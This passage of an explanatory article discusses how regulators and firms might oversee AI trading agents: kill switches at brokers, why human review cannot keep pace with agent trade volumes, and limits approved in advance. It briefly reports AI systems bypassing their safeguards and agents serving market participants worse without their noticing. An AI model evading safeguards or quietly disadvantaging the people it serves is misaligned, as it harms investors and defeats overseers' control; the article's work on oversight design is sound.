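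It would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. Firms don't always have to disclose this, and an agent might send its orders through an ordinary program. Brokers and exchanges are the best places for a kill switch, since they can refuse an order however the agent behaves. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems bypassed their safeguards, and wants to identify credible points for intervention before writing formal rules, according to NDTV Profit.

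### When decisions come faster than people can review them

Many firms plan to keep a person in charge of their agents, and 80 percent of the firms in the October survey used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control. This works as long as there are few decisions. If an investment firm's agents propose 200 trades a minute and a careful review takes 30 seconds, the firm needs 100 reviewers. A single reviewer would have a backlog of 1,980 trades after ten minutes and would need more than 16 hours to clear it.

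The firm could ask him to review only the largest 1 percent. That is two trades a minute, just within his capacity. But trading surges in a crisis, when careful review matters most. If trading rose eightfold, roughly as it did during the 2010 crash, he would face 16 large trades a minute and could check one in eight. He would have to delay the rest or approve them unread.

Breeden said in her speech that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Human approval also works only if the approver can recognise a bad decision. Participants in Anthropic's market could not tell which agent had served them worse, even afterwards, and an approver who sees only one firm's trades can't tell that many other firms are about to make the same sale.

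Slow approval could still make a crash less severe, even if reviewers approved every order. If some reviewers take one minute and others take thirty, their firms' orders reach the market at different times, much as they do when Kohli's agents spread out their trades. A random delay would have the same effect at a lower cost. However, neither would suit a market maker, whose offers would be out of date by the time they reached the market.

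People can supervise fast agents more effectively by approving their limits in advance. A manager could decide how much an agent may hold, how much it may borrow and how quickly it may sell, and leave the broker's computers to enforce those limits. The manager would have time to think about each limit and test it against past crashes. But a limit that protects one firm can still force it to sell at the same time as everyone else, so a regulator would have to compare limits across firms and ask some firms to choose different limits.
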